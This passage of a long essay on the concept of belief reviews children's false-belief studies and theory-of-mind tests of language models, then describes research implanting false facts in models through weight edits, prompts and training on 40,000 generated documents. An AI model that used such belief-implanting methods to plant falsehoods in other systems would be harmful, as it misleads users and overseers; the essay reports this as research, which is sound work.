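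In 1989 Chris Moore and colleagues tested children's understanding of "know" and "think" by giving them conflicting advice. One speaker says she knows that something is in one place, another says he thinks it is somewhere else, and the child has to decide whom to follow. Three-year-olds chose at random, while four-year-olds tended to follow the speaker who said she knew. In a later version of the experiment, German-speaking children did better than chance only at five, and even then not on every pair of verbs.

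Zimmer and colleagues measured where younger children looked, so the children didn't have to choose or answer. They tested 199 children aged 27 months and 131 aged 36 months. Even the younger group responded differently to "know" and "think", with a preference for "know". Zimmer concludes that children have some implicit understanding of these verbs before they can show it explicitly. But the children might have learned only that people who say "I know" sound sure and are usually right.

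Another experiment, by Rachel Dudley and colleagues (2015), suggests that three-year-olds haven't yet learned that people can only know what is true. An adult who hears "Ana doesn't know that the toy is in the red box" can work out that the toy is in the red box. The three-year-olds didn't draw this conclusion. They seemed to treat "know" like "think", which leaves open whether the claim is true. Most children of that age have been saying "know" for a year, so they evidently start using the word, and may even use it to report their own ignorance, before they master its connection with truth.

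### Maxi's chocolate

The false-belief task is modelled on a story that Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published in 1983. Maxi puts some chocolate in a cupboard and goes out, and while he is away his mother moves it to another cupboard. The child has to say where Maxi will look for it when he comes back. Dennett and other philosophers had suggested the idea for such a test five years earlier, in a discussion of whether chimpanzees understand minds. Maxi's belief has to be false because a child could otherwise get the right answer by saying where the chocolate is, without considering what Maxi thinks.

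None of Wimmer and Perner's three-year-olds answered correctly. Children began to succeed between ages four and six. In a simpler task from 1987, a child opens a Smarties box and finds a pencil instead of sweets. The experimenter then asks what a friend who hasn't looked inside will think is in the box, and many three-year-olds say "a pencil".

Alison Gopnik and Janet Astington (1988) asked children what they had thought was in the box before it was opened, and many three-year-olds again said pencils. This is a problem for Davidson's argument about the coin in his pocket. These children plainly expected sweets and were surprised, but they don't seem to recognise that they used to believe something false. Davidson could reply that they did recognise this for a moment and then misunderstood the question. Still, their answers are some evidence that a person can be surprised without having a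 belief about what they believed before.

In 2001 Wellman, David Cross and Julianne Watson combined the results of 178 studies of false-belief tasks. Fewer than 20 per cent of children aged two and a half answered correctly, compared with about half of children a year older, and the proportion kept rising with age. Most of these tasks have two possible answers, so a child who guessed would be right half the time, but the youngest children did much worse because they consistently chose the place where the object really was. The pattern was similar across countries and versions of the task. Wellman and his colleagues concluded that children's understanding of the mind changes in these years, and that younger children don't fail just because the task is awkward.

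To answer the question about Maxi, however, a child also has to keep two locations in mind and resist naming the one where she knows the chocolate is. Children who are better at holding back an obvious response tend to do better on false-belief tasks. A child who fails may therefore understand that Maxi is mistaken but be unable to use this in her answer. Passing is better evidence of what a child understands than failing is, provided she passes several versions and can say why Maxi looks where he does.

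### Steps in a different order

Wellman and David Liu (2004) wanted to know what children understand before they can pass the false-belief task. They gave children a series of short tasks with similar toys and questions, and found that most children who passed a harder task had also passed the easier ones. The table gives examples of the five steps, from easiest to hardest.

| What the child has to understand | Example |
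|---|---|
| People want different things | The child prefers biscuits and a man prefers carrots. Which snack will he choose? |
| People believe different things | The child thinks a cat is in the garage, and a girl thinks it is in the bushes. Nobody tells the child who is right. Where will the girl look? |
| Someone who hasn't looked may not know | The child has looked in a drawer. Does a girl who hasn't looked know what is in it? |
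| A belief can be false | The child has found a pencil in a sweet box. What will a boy who hasn't looked think is in it? |
| People can hide their feelings | A boy is sad but doesn't want his friends to notice. How will he try to look? |

Children can understand that a girl will act on an opinion different from theirs before they understand that she will act on one they know to be false. If a concept of belief has to include the possibility of error, children who understand only the first of these have only part of the concept.

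Studies of Chinese children found that the second and third steps may come in the opposite order, with children understanding who knows something before they understand that people have different opinions. One possible reason is that Chinese parents talk to their children more about what people know than about what they think. If both orders occur in normal development, and if the tasks measure what they are meant to, neither kind of understanding presupposes the other. The order of learning seldom bears so directly on presupposition, and it does here because the order varies. The first step comes first in both groups, so the order provides no such evidence about desire and belief.

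### Whether language helps

A sentence like "Miriam's friend thought that Miriam baked the bread" can be true even if Miriam didn't bake it. De Villiers and de Villiers have long argued that learning such sentences helps children reason about false beliefs, because the sentences let them represent a false claim as somebody's opinion. A picture of Miriam baking can't represent the claim that way unless something else marks it as her friend's mistake.

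A 2025 study followed 258 children aged three to five from poorer communities for several months. At the beginning, vocabulary, self-control and understanding of sentences that report what someone said all helped to explain the children's scores on false-belief tasks. By the end, understanding of these sentences made the main direct contribution, though vocabulary and self-control had contributed indirectly. The grammar test resembles the false-belief task, however, because children must also set aside what they know to be true, for example when they report something false that Anna said about a sleeping boy. When researchers removed this conflict from the grammar test, a Dutch study no longer found a connection with false-belief scores, but an English one still did.

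Training experiments give better evidence of cause and effect. Courtney Hale and Helen Tager-Flusberg (2003) worked with preschool children who had failed false-belief tasks. One group practised sentences reporting something untrue that a person had said, and the researchers corrected their mistakes. These children also improved on false-belief tasks. A second group practised relative clauses, such as "the girl who is jumping", and did not improve on false-belief tasks. A third group practised false-belief stories and improved on those, but not on sentences about what people said. These results suggest that practising such sentences helps children understand false belief but isn't the only way to improve.

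In the same year Heidemarie Lohmann and Michael Tomasello tried several kinds of training with three-year-olds. In some sessions they used deceptive objects, which look like one thing but are actually another. Children who saw the objects with hardly any talk about them didn't improve. Children did improve if the experimenter discussed what the objects seemed to be and what they really were, even without using words like "think". They also improved if they heard sentences with "think" and "know" without seeing deceptive objects. Training that combined the discussion with these sentences worked best.

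*Worse Theory of Mind in Only-Children Compared to Children With Siblings* calls sentences of this type a prerequisite for understanding false beliefs, which is a stronger claim than these experiments support. Studies of Cantonese, which hardly marks this construction, count against the claim. Cantonese-speaking children did poorly on the grammar test even at six, and mastering the construction did not seem to be a prerequisite for understanding false beliefs.

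Parents differ in how much they talk about the mind. *Linguistic Markers of Theory of Mind in Spontaneous Speech* describes a study in which mothers talked about pictures with their two- to four-year-olds. The more mental-state words a mother used, the better her child later did on a false-belief task, even after accounting for the child's earlier scores and language ability. Children with better early scores did not later hear more of these words, so the mothers probably weren't just responding to what their children already understood.

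### Learning to sign late

Deaf children provide a natural test of whether conversation matters. Those with hearing parents often have nobody at home who signs fluently, and they encounter less talk about mental states than hearing children. They also do worse on false-belief tasks, according to *Rethinking the Relationship between Social Experience and False-Belief Understanding*. Deaf children of deaf parents show no such delay, according to *Differential Effects of the Home Language and Literacy Environment on Child Language*, so deafness itself isn't the reason.

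Deaf children in Nicaragua developed their own sign language after new schools brought them together in the late 1970s. The first pupils learned a rudimentary form, which younger pupils later enriched. Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas (2009) gave adults and teenagers from this community a false-belief task with pictures, which required very little language. The adults who had learned the early form used few signs for mental states and generally failed the task. Over two years of testing, signers whose language improved also got better at understanding false beliefs.

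The study was small, but its result is striking because many years among other people hadn't been enough for these adults to pass the task. The result also bears on the reflective requirement. The adults surely had beliefs about their families and where their friends lived. It is hard to see how they could have had them if having beliefs requires the concept of belief in Roskies's robust sense, which includes understanding other people's false beliefs. Davidson could say that they had a thinner concept that the task didn't measure, but then the study doesn't support his claim that the concept comes from language.

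### What infants expect

In 2005 Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon published evidence that children understand false beliefs long before they can talk about them. Infants of 15 months watched a person hide a toy in one of two boxes. In the crucial version, the toy then moved to the other box without her seeing it. The infants looked longer when she reached into the box that now held the toy than when she reached into the one where she had left it. Since infants tend to look longer at what they don't expect, Onishi and Baillargeon concluded that the infants had expected her to act on her false belief.

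Victoria Southgate and colleagues (2007) found that, before a person acted, 25-month-olds looked toward the box where the person would wrongly expect to find a ball. Other studies relied on toddlers' actions. In *Toddlers' social evaluations of agents who act on false beliefs*, Woo (2022) found that toddlers take account of what someone meant to do for another person, even if the attempt failed because of a false belief about a toy's location.

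Supporters of early understanding say that infants already have the concept of belief and that three-year-olds fail the question about Maxi because it is hard to answer. Critics have offered simpler explanations. Infants may have learned that people look for things where they last saw them, without any idea of what those people are thinking. Powell, Hobbs and colleagues (2017) note that children could also pass some of the tasks by keeping track of who knows and who doesn't, without attributing a false belief to anyone.

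Ian Apperly and Stephen Butterfill proposed that people have two systems. One develops early and works quickly, but can track only simple things, such as where someone expects an object to be. The other develops later and works more slowly, but can also handle how someone thinks of the object. Moll, Ni and Stekeler (2022) propose that the early understanding is practical. A toddler can respond suitably to a misinformed person she is playing with, but she can't stand back and judge that the person is wrong until preschool age. On either proposal, infants have a forerunner of the concept of belief that lacks some of that concept's connections to other concepts.

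### Where the replications stand

Many of the original results have not been replicated, so these explanations matter less. Schuwerk, Priewasser and colleagues (2018), in *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity*, failed twice to replicate Southgate's result, first with 48 children and then with 78. Doerrenberg, Rakoczy and Liszkowski (2018) tried four non-verbal measures on 66 two-year-olds. They could not replicate the earlier results with anticipatory looking or with a task in which the child communicates with an adult.

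*A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)* (Kampis, Kármán and colleagues, 2021) used the original study's films, and two of the original researchers worked on it. Only about half of the 160 children looked to the right place even when they didn't have to consider anyone's beliefs. The films don't reliably get two-year-olds to predict what a person will do, so researchers can't use them to find out whether children that age understand false beliefs.

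Onishi and Baillargeon's experiment has also failed to replicate in at least two studies. Zimmer cites a review of 65 published and unpublished studies of this kind, in which failures and partial successes outnumbered full successes. An analysis of the published work found signs that journals had favoured small studies with large effects. Defenders reply that some failed replications changed details that matter to young children.

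Supporters and critics worked together on ManyBabies 2, the largest project so far. The preprint *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues, 2025) reports its first results, and Zimmer's dissertation includes the full manuscript. The project tested 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months in 37 laboratories, and 703 adults. Participants watched a cartoon bear chase a mouse through a forked tunnel with a box at each exit. The mouse hid in one box and then moved to the other. In one version the bear saw the move, and in the other it had turned away before the mouse first hid. The researchers measured which exit participants looked at while the bear was in the tunnel.

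Of the time adults spent looking at the two exits, roughly 58 per cent was on the exit by the mouse when the bear had seen where the mouse went, and roughly 38 per cent when it hadn't. Toddlers looked at that exit more when the bear hadn't seen (about 66 per cent) than when it had (about 56 per cent). The data were about 21 times as likely under a statistical model that included a difference between the two versions as under one that left it out, so this result is hard to dismiss as chance. The toddlers' first looks gave much weaker evidence of a difference.

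Nobody has a good explanation for these results yet. The toddlers mostly watched the mouse, while the adults kept glancing at the bear to see whether it was watching, so the toddlers may have lost track of what the bear had seen. The researchers also suggest, without direct evidence, that toddlers expected the mouse to help the bear by giving away its hiding place. The experiment compared knowledge with ignorance and did not involve a false belief. The researchers say that adults can now be tested on true and false beliefs, but that the toddlers' results must be explained before research with toddlers moves on. There is still no secure evidence that children understand false beliefs before they can talk about them, though nobody has proved that they don't.

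### Order and presupposition

A recording of a child using a word shows that she had begun to use it by then, though she may have said it earlier when nobody was listening. Likewise, passing a false-belief task shows that she understood what it tests by then, but not when she first understood it. Training can show that an experience leads to a kind of understanding, but understanding something doesn't always presuppose what caused it. Glasses may help a child learn to read, for example, but she can read without knowing what glasses are.

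Better infant studies would not settle whether having the concept of belief requires having other concepts. Even if a very large experiment confirmed that 15-month-olds expect people to act on false beliefs, a supporter of the prerequisite view could say that the infants have only a forerunner of the concept, because they can't yet connect it with truth, evidence or being wrong. An opponent who credits them with the concept itself would predict the same looking times.

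The evidence makes it unlikely that children master the whole web of related concepts before they start to talk about minds. They grasp some of these concepts early, such as what people want and what they can see. But three-year-olds say "know" before they conclude that what somebody knows is true, and talking about what people say and think seems to help them understand that people can be mistaken. This fits Sellars's picture of a learner who begins with separate habits and later masters the concepts together.

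## Tests of belief and knowledge concepts in language models

*Theory of mind* is psychologists' term for the ability to work out what others believe, know, want or see, and to predict from this what they will do. Researchers now test language models for it with written stories like the one about Maxi's chocolate.

In an early and much-discussed study, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, Kosinski (2023) gave eleven models 40 false-belief tasks. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote the tasks from scratch so that the models couldn't have memorised them. Each task had one story in which somebody was mistaken, three closely matched stories in which the person was not mistaken, and a reversed version of all four. A model solved a task only if it answered all 16 questions about these stories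 correctly. A model that chose at random between two answers to each question would solve a task about once in 65,000 attempts.

The older and smaller models solved none of the tasks. Two models from November 2022 and March 2023 solved 20 per cent, and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 solved 75 per cent, about as many as six-year-old children. These models are long out of date, but in later studies researchers still debate what such scores mean.

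The new stories rule out word-for-word memory of published tests, and the matched stories rule out simple shortcuts such as always giving the answer on a label. But psychologists have written about false-belief tasks for forty years, and a model's training data may include hundreds of them. The model could have learned the usual pattern of these stories, which would help it with new stories that follow that pattern.

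### Sam and the see-through bag

In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023), Ullman replied to an early version of Kosinski's study, which had compared GPT-3.5 to nine-year-olds. Ullman looked for stories that would produce different results, and used some of the same stories as Kosinski.

In one test, a bag is full of popcorn and contains no chocolate, but is labelled "chocolate". Sam, who has never seen the bag before, finds it and reads the label, but can't see what is inside. The model then has to complete sentences about the story. GPT-3.5 correctly completed the sentence about what Sam finds when she opens the bag with "popcorn". It also had to complete a sentence about what she believes is in the bag, and another in which she is delighted to have found the bag because of what she loves eating. The last sentence involves a desire as well as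 a belief, since Sam has reason to be delighted only if she thinks the bag contains something she likes.

Ullman then changed the story to say that the bag is made of transparent plastic and its contents are visible. Sam still reads the label, but she can see the popcorn, so she shouldn't believe that the bag is full of chocolate. The table gives the probability of each completion.

| Sentence | Original bag | See-through bag |
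|---|---|---|
| Sam believes that the bag is full of … | chocolate 99%, popcorn 0% | chocolate 95%, popcorn 0% |
| Sam is delighted to have found the bag. She loves eating … | chocolate 82%, popcorn 14% | popcorn 58%, chocolate 36% |

GPT-3.5 got the belief wrong in the altered story. Its two answers also don't fit together well, because someone who thinks she has found chocolate has no reason to be delighted because she loves popcorn. Even the better answer depended on spacing. Ullman had at first accidentally typed an extra space before one of the sentences, and with that space the most likely completion was "chocolate" again.

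Ullman tried three more changes to the story. In one, Sam can't read. In another, a friend she trusts has told her that the bag contains popcorn. In the third, she filled the bag and wrote the label herself. GPT-3.5 still gave "chocolate" a probability of 87 to 98 per cent as what Sam believes is in the bag. He got similar results with a story in which John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves it to a box. GPT-3.5 still gave the basket as the place where John thinks the cat is, even when Mark had phoned to tell him about the move. It gave the same answer for Mark, who had moved the cat himself.

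Ullman's changes are a good test of the word requirement. To understand "believe", a speaker must appreciate what gives people their beliefs, and Ullman varied whether Sam could see, read, remember or hear about the popcorn. GPT-3.5 had learned that people in such stories are mistaken, but it apparently hadn't learned what causes their mistakes.

Ullman argues that a few failures can outweigh many successes. He compares a machine that gives the right answer to a hundred sums like 5 × 5 but can't work out 213 × 261. The failure suggests that the machine memorised the easy answers, not that it learned to multiply with 99 per cent accuracy. The comparison is fair if the altered stories need only the understanding that the original ones were supposed to test, but they may need something else as well. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, changed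 the see-through story a little at a time to find out where models go wrong. Their results suggest that models often fail to infer that a person who sees a transparent container will recognise what is in it. This would count against a model's having mastered "believe" if the model doesn't grasp how seeing leads to believing, but not if it just doesn't know enough about transparent plastic.

### How people do on the same stories

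Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 with 1,907 people on several tests in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*. They ran each test in 15 separate chats and added new stories to the published ones. They included control stories in which the second character moves a different object, so a model couldn't succeed by ignoring the last place mentioned. The people and the models got nearly everything right on the ordinary false-belief stories.

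The researchers then used altered stories like Ullman's. The GPT models did badly, as they had before, but the 757 people who took this part also failed on half of the alterations. Perhaps they recognised a familiar kind of story and stopped reading closely, or didn't consider that people can see into a glass box. Either way, they surely had the concept of belief, so a model's failure on a single alteration is poor evidence that it lacks the concept. Failing on all of them, as GPT-3.5 did, is stronger evidence.

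Another of their tests shows how training a model to be careful can affect its score. In one story, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa comes round and calls them horrible. The researchers asked whether Lisa knew that the curtains were new. The expected answer is that she didn't, but GPT-4 usually answered that the story didn't make this clear. When they asked instead whether it was *more likely* that Lisa knew or that she didn't, GPT-4 got every story right. It had evidently worked out what Lisa probably knew, and Strachan and colleagues think it didn't say so at first because developers train such models not to assert things without enough evidence.

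Llama 2 did better than people on the original version of this test, but its score was misleading. The right answer was always that the speaker didn't know, so a model that attributed ignorance to everyone would get full marks. The researchers wrote new versions of the stories in which the speaker's remark implied that she did know, and others in which it implied nothing either way. GPT-4 changed its answers accordingly, while Llama 2 answered both kinds in much the same way.

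### Newer models

Many recent models are *reasoning models*, which are trained to write out intermediate steps before they answer. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, tested four of them: GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini. They also tested Claude with its reasoning switched off. They wrote new stories on the same principles as Ullman's, because his might by then have been in the training text.

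In De Haan and colleagues' version of the see-through bag, Jake finds a transparent shoebox of children's toys labelled "Nike shoes". The reasoning models nearly always answered that he would believe it contained toys. They also did well when Jake couldn't read a road sign, when a friend had told him what was in the box, and when somebody phoned to say an object had moved. Claude without reasoning made more mistakes. In one story Jake packs the toys and writes the misleading label himself, and Claude answered that he would then believe the label. When the researchers asked why, it withdrew the answer, explaining that Jake had only just put the toys in the box. The researchers take such cases to show that reasoning mainly helps models find answers they were already capable of giving.

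Nearly all of the models still failed on two altered stories. In one, Adu puts a flower in a transparent bag of water and goes to school, and Lin moves it to an aquarium. In the other, Adu leaves the flower *on* a chest and Lin moves it onto a suitcase. Adu should see where the flower is when he comes back into the room, but the models mostly answered that he would look in the old place. In its reasoning, Claude described the second story as a classic false-belief task.

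De Haan and colleagues suggest that people find these stories easy because they picture the room. They may be right, but the story about the chest omits a detail in Ullman's original, that the character looks around. A careful reader could therefore think that Adu still expects to find the flower on the chest as he comes through the door. With only one story for each alteration, these failures are weak evidence. Published results on such alterations don't yet seem to include the leading models released in 2026, so it is unclear whether the difficulty persists.

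De Haan and colleagues also reproduce results from a longer test with questions about both true and false beliefs in reworded stories. OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model, answered every question about a false belief correctly but only 36 per cent of those about a true belief. GPT-4o, which doesn't reason in this way, did better on true beliefs (80.5 per cent) than on false ones (38.5 per cent). If the test had covered only false beliefs, o1-preview would have had a perfect score, even though it seems to have answered as if people were mistaken when they weren't.

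A model can use what it has read about psychology even when the test stories are new. In a study in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Alice leaves her violin in a blue container and goes outside. Her sister moves the violin to a red container, then rearranges all four containers in the room. GPT-5 had to estimate how likely Alice was to look first in each container. It gave the blue one 80 to 85 per cent, compared with 59 to 71 per cent for human answers. In about half of its written reasoning, GPT-5 mentioned research findings on how often people choose the original container, although those studies typically used only two containers. GPT-5 can therefore reach the right answer by drawing on published research, which a four-year-old can't do. This doesn't show that GPT-5 lacks the concept of belief, since a student who had read the same research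 might reason in the same way.

### From what people believe to what they do

A speaker who understands "believe" should also understand that people act on their beliefs. Suppose Ana picks up a carton of milk in a shop and can't tell from the outside that it has gone sour. We can ask whether she knows that the milk is sour, whether she will pay for it or complain, and whether it would be reasonable for her to pay. Anyone who realises that she doesn't know should find the other two questions easy.

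*SimpleToM* (2024) tests models with questions of these kinds about short stories in which one person lacks some information about an everyday situation. The leading models of the time were much better at saying what the person knew than at predicting or judging what she did. This gap suggests that a model can correctly answer questions about what someone knows without completely grasping the concepts of belief and knowledge. Brandom would say that such a model draws some of the right conclusions from "Ana doesn't know" and misses others.

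The stories still test only what a model says about other people's actions. A model might predict what somebody will do but not use that prediction in its own choices. For example, when playing rock, paper, scissors against someone who always plays rock, it may predict "rock" every time and still fail to play paper. *Position* (2024) calls the ability to predict *literal* theory of mind and the ability to respond suitably *functional* theory of mind, and argues that existing tests measure only the literal kind. In experiments with simple games and very simple partners, models could be good at one and poor at the other. They sometimes played well despite predicting poorly, so functional theory of mind isn't just a more advanced form of the literal kind. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same problem as a gap between knowing and doing.

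Tests of action are harder to pass by repeating familiar answers about mistaken characters, but players can fail them for reasons other than not understanding belief. A player who predicts that their opponent will play rock but doesn't play paper may be bad at planning, or may not be trying to win. Someone who explained Ana's purchase perfectly but played badly would still understand what belief is.

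*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) reports a more demanding test of action, in which models had to plan a series of actions that would lead others to hold certain beliefs, without talking them into it. GPT-5 completed around 80 per cent of the tasks, more than the human participants did, though changes of context affected it more. Failing a question about a situation predicted failing the matching task for some models but not for GPT-5, so we can't assume that answering questions about beliefs is always easier than doing the tasks. GPT-5's success also makes it implausible that language models in general can only talk about beliefs and not use them.

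Few of these tests examine desire separately. One exception describes what a person does at home and asks what she believes and what she is trying to achieve. In the results that de Haan and colleagues reproduce, o1-preview answered 96 per cent of the questions about beliefs correctly but only 51 per cent of those about goals, and the other models listed also did worse on goals. Children, by contrast, talk about what people want before what people think. These results are a reason not to assume that models learn the two concepts in the order that children do. They don't show that models understand belief without understanding desire, because the questions about goals may be harder for reasons unrelated to the concepts.

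### Acknowledging a false belief

In *Belief in the Machine*, Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) wrote 13,000 questions, divided into 13 tasks, to test how well language models distinguish facts, beliefs and knowledge. They tested 15 models at first and 24 in the version that *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2025.

In one task, the user makes a statement like "I believe that spiders have six legs" and then asks "Do I believe that spiders have six legs?" The model can answer yes, no or undeterminable, and the right answer is always yes. The publisher's summary, Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), reports that models released from May 2024 onwards were on average 34.3 per cent less likely to acknowledge a false belief than a true one, compared with 38.6 per cent for older models. When the question was about someone else,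 as in "Mary believes that …", accuracy fell by only 1.6 per cent in the newer models and 15.5 per cent in the older ones.

The right answer is yes because the question is about the user, not about spiders. It doesn't matter whether the belief is true, just as it doesn't matter in Jim's report of what John believes about the tie. Acknowledging a belief doesn't mean agreeing with it. A psychiatrist may need to establish that a patient believes the neighbours are spying on her before deciding what to do. "Yes, you believe that, but it isn't so" is also a good answer.

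The paper's title says that models can't reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact. The figures for Mary don't support such a general conclusion about the newer models. If these models confused what somebody believes with what is true, they would make the same mistake about Mary's beliefs as they do about the user's. Something about the user's own beliefs must cause the difficulty.

One explanation is that developers train assistants to correct users' errors. Suzgun and colleagues noticed that the models corrected the user when they should have acknowledged the belief. The question is also easy to misread, because people who have just said what they believe rarely need to ask whether they believe it. A listener might reasonably suppose that the user wants to know whether she is right. This reason for misreading doesn't apply to the question about Mary.

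Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, tested this explanation on ten models with publicly available weights, some of them from 2026. They replaced "believe" with other expressions and found that the difference in accuracy between true and false claims varied greatly. With "I believe", the models were right 28 percentage points more often when the claim was true. With "I vaguely remember", the difference was 50 points. With "I seriously doubt", they were right 14 points more often when the claim was false, which is what we would expect if they were checking facts, since a user who doubts a false claim is right. The five largest models usually acknowledged a false belief if the user was up to 80 per cent confident in it, but much less often if the user was 100 per cent confident.

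Many of the models wrote out their reasoning, and in about 43 per cent of the sampled answers they mainly checked whether the claim was true. When the claim was false, these answers were right 25 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for the rest. Fact-checking may not have caused the errors, because some wordings might both encourage fact-checking and make the question harder. To test this, Nguyen and Salim added an instruction that required, allowed or forbade fact-checking. The table shows how often the models were right about false claims.

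| What the user says | No instruction | Must check | May check | Must not check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I believe", "I think" and two similar expressions | 48.3% | 37.2% | 56.8% | 80.7% |
| "I vaguely remember" | 33.4% | 25.0% | 39.3% | 62.0% |
| "I am 80% confident" | 57.0% | 36.0% | 59.1% | 81.5% |
| "I seriously doubt" | 69.1% | 61.2% | 72.0% | 80.6% |

One sentence of instruction could hardly have given the models the concept of a false belief if they lacked it, so these results support the view that the models often answer the wrong question. This may not explain every error, since about a fifth of the answers in the first row were still wrong after the instruction. Nguyen and Salim also didn't test the leading commercial models, which may behave differently.

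Success on this test would not be very informative either. Because the right answer is always yes, a short program could get full marks by turning "I believe that …" into "Yes, you believe that …" without representing anybody's beliefs. In about 17 per cent of the sample, the models' reasoning mainly repeated what the user had said, which an instruction not to check facts may partly encourage. A better test would include questions with other answers. Nguyen and Salim suggest "Do I not believe it?", and one could also ask whether somebody who *used to* believe that spiders have six legs still does, or whether she ever knew it. The last question would test whether the model understands that people can know only what is true, which three-year-olds seem not to have learned.

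### Whether a test for children is valid for a model

Kosinski concluded that a model has theory of mind if it passes the tests that psychologists use with children. He argued that the only alternative is to admit that the tests don't measure theory of mind.

Ullman rejects both options. A child who passes a false-belief task has read nothing about such tasks, has heard far less language than a model has processed, and presumably has a mind that works much like ours. Given this background, the most likely explanation of her answer is that she understood what Maxi thinks. A model's answer lacks this background, so we can trust the test for children and still doubt it for models. Similarly, nobody feels obliged to reply to a machine that plays a recorded "Have a nice day", though it would be rude to ignore a shop assistant who said it.

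The argument shows why a model's score needs separate support, but it can't justify dismissing whatever a model does. Ullman himself thinks that machines could in principle have theory of mind. In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) recommend gradually building a case by ruling out rival explanations one by one, as researchers do with animals and infants. They mention that Kosinski had not ruled out learned associations. They also warn against the opposite mistake of assuming that the simplest explanation must be right.

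Van Dijk (2025) notes in *Theory of mind in language, minds, and machines* that a child has to set aside her own belief to pass a false-belief test, and that the test is arguably meant to measure how she handles this conflict. It isn't clear that a model has any belief of its own to set aside. Strachan and colleagues similarly suggest that if a model has no perspective of its own on the room, tracking where a character left something may be no harder for it than tracking anything else in the story.

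Language models and young children make different mistakes on false-belief tests. Young children who fail tend to ignore the false belief, whereas GPT-3.5 and o1-preview tended to attribute a false belief to people who could see or already knew where the object was. So a model that scores as well as a six-year-old has not necessarily reached the same stage of development. *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026), the abstract of a talk, goes further and suggests that current models succeed and fail in patterns unlike those of any natural intelligence.

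Van Dijk also warns against concluding too much when a model fails a test. Psychologists can sometimes test people's thinking separately from their language. For example, some people who have largely lost their language after brain damage can still solve logic puzzles or work out what others are thinking. A test of a language model nearly always uses words, so a wrong answer may come from the phrasing of the question. He recommends asking each question in several wordings and treating understanding as a matter of degree, as we do with people.

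How much this matters to the word requirement depends on what it takes to understand a word. Brandom's account of concepts suggests that it takes using the word correctly in a wide range of cases. If so, a varied set of tests directly samples that ability, and the model needn't reach its answers the way a child does. Someone who thinks understanding depends on what produces the answers can accept every score and still want to know what happens inside the model.

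## Whether a model's apparent beliefs are connected to one another

Under the content requirement, a language model that believes something should also accept much of what follows from it. Mrs T said that McKinley was assassinated, but she no longer accepted much of what follows from that.

Simply questioning a model is a weak test of whether its apparent beliefs are connected, because its training text may have contained a fact's consequences as well as the fact itself. Researchers therefore change one fact in a model, usually to something false, and ask about other things that would be different if the new fact were true.

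### Giving Prince a brother

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, asked several kinds of question about each fact they changed. One of their example edits falsely makes Nicholas Carminowe the brother of the musician Prince. A model that believed this and knew the basic facts about both men should answer as follows.

| Question | Answer after the change | What the model has to connect |
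|---|---|---|
| Who is Nicholas Carminowe's brother? | Prince | If Nicholas is Prince's brother, Prince is his |
| What do Prince's siblings do for a living? | The answer now includes Nicholas's occupation | The new fact and a fact about Nicholas |
| Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Nicholas is one of them | The new fact and Prince's founding of the label |
| Who are Prince Roger Nelson's siblings? | Nicholas is one of them | Prince's two names |
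| Who is Prince's sibling, apart from Nicholas? | Tyka Nelson | A new brother doesn't replace an existing sibling |

A sixth kind of question checks that unrelated facts stay the same. Prince's mother, for example, should still be who she was before.

Cohen and colleagues used three methods that adjust a model's weights. They counted a change only if the model then gave the new answer to the direct question, and they left out follow-up questions that it had got wrong before the change. Average accuracy on the remaining follow-up questions was still only between 38 and 66 per cent. The models were nearly always right when a question used another name for the same person, but they were much worse at combining the new fact with another one. GPT-2, the oldest of them, did this correctly between 14 and 39 per cent of the time, depending on the method. It also answered only 34 to 39 per cent of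 the questions about facts that should have stayed the same correctly, although it had got them all right before the change.

This last result makes the others hard to interpret. If an operation gave a patient a false memory and also made him forget his mother's name, his failure to draw conclusions from the memory would be better evidence about the operation than about how his ordinary beliefs are connected. The experiments show that a model can repeat a new fact without believing it, but not that the facts it learned in ordinary training are just as isolated.

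The models did better when the researchers left the weights unchanged and began the question with "Imagine that", followed by the new fact. One model, LLaMA, scored 29 percentage points higher this way than with one of the editing methods. It could evidently draw many of the right conclusions, but the edit hadn't led it to draw them. However, drawing conclusions from something imagined isn't the same as believing it. Anyone can imagine that Prince had a brother called Nicholas and work out who Nicholas's other siblings would be, without believing that Nicholas existed.

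### Teaching a model that cakes bake at 450 degrees

These models date from 2023 or earlier. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used a more recent model, Llama 3.3 70B, and looked for more distant consequences. They tried to make it accept 24 false claims, one at a time. One claim was that people normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F.

They compared three ways of doing this. The first was a *prompt*, a set of instructions the model reads before a conversation. Another model wrote 20 persuasive versions, and the researchers used the most effective. The second was a direct edit to the weights, much like those Cohen and colleagues had tested. The third was further training. A model wrote articles, textbook passages and other documents that treated the claim as true, and the researchers trained Llama on 40,000 of them, mixed with an equal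 number of ordinary web pages.

They then measured three things. *Generality* is whether the model uses the claim when nobody has mentioned it. To test this, they asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a bakery kitchen and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends partly on how hot the ovens run. *Robustness* is whether the model maintains the claim under scrutiny. They told the model that its recent training had included something false and that it should answer from common sense. They also asked it to find the mistake in a text that made the claim, and had a second model argue against the claim for four turns. *Internal likeness* is whether the model's activations for the claim resemble those for things it already took to be true.

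| Method | Does the model use the claim elsewhere? | Does the claim survive a challenge? | Does an ordinary probe classify it as true? |
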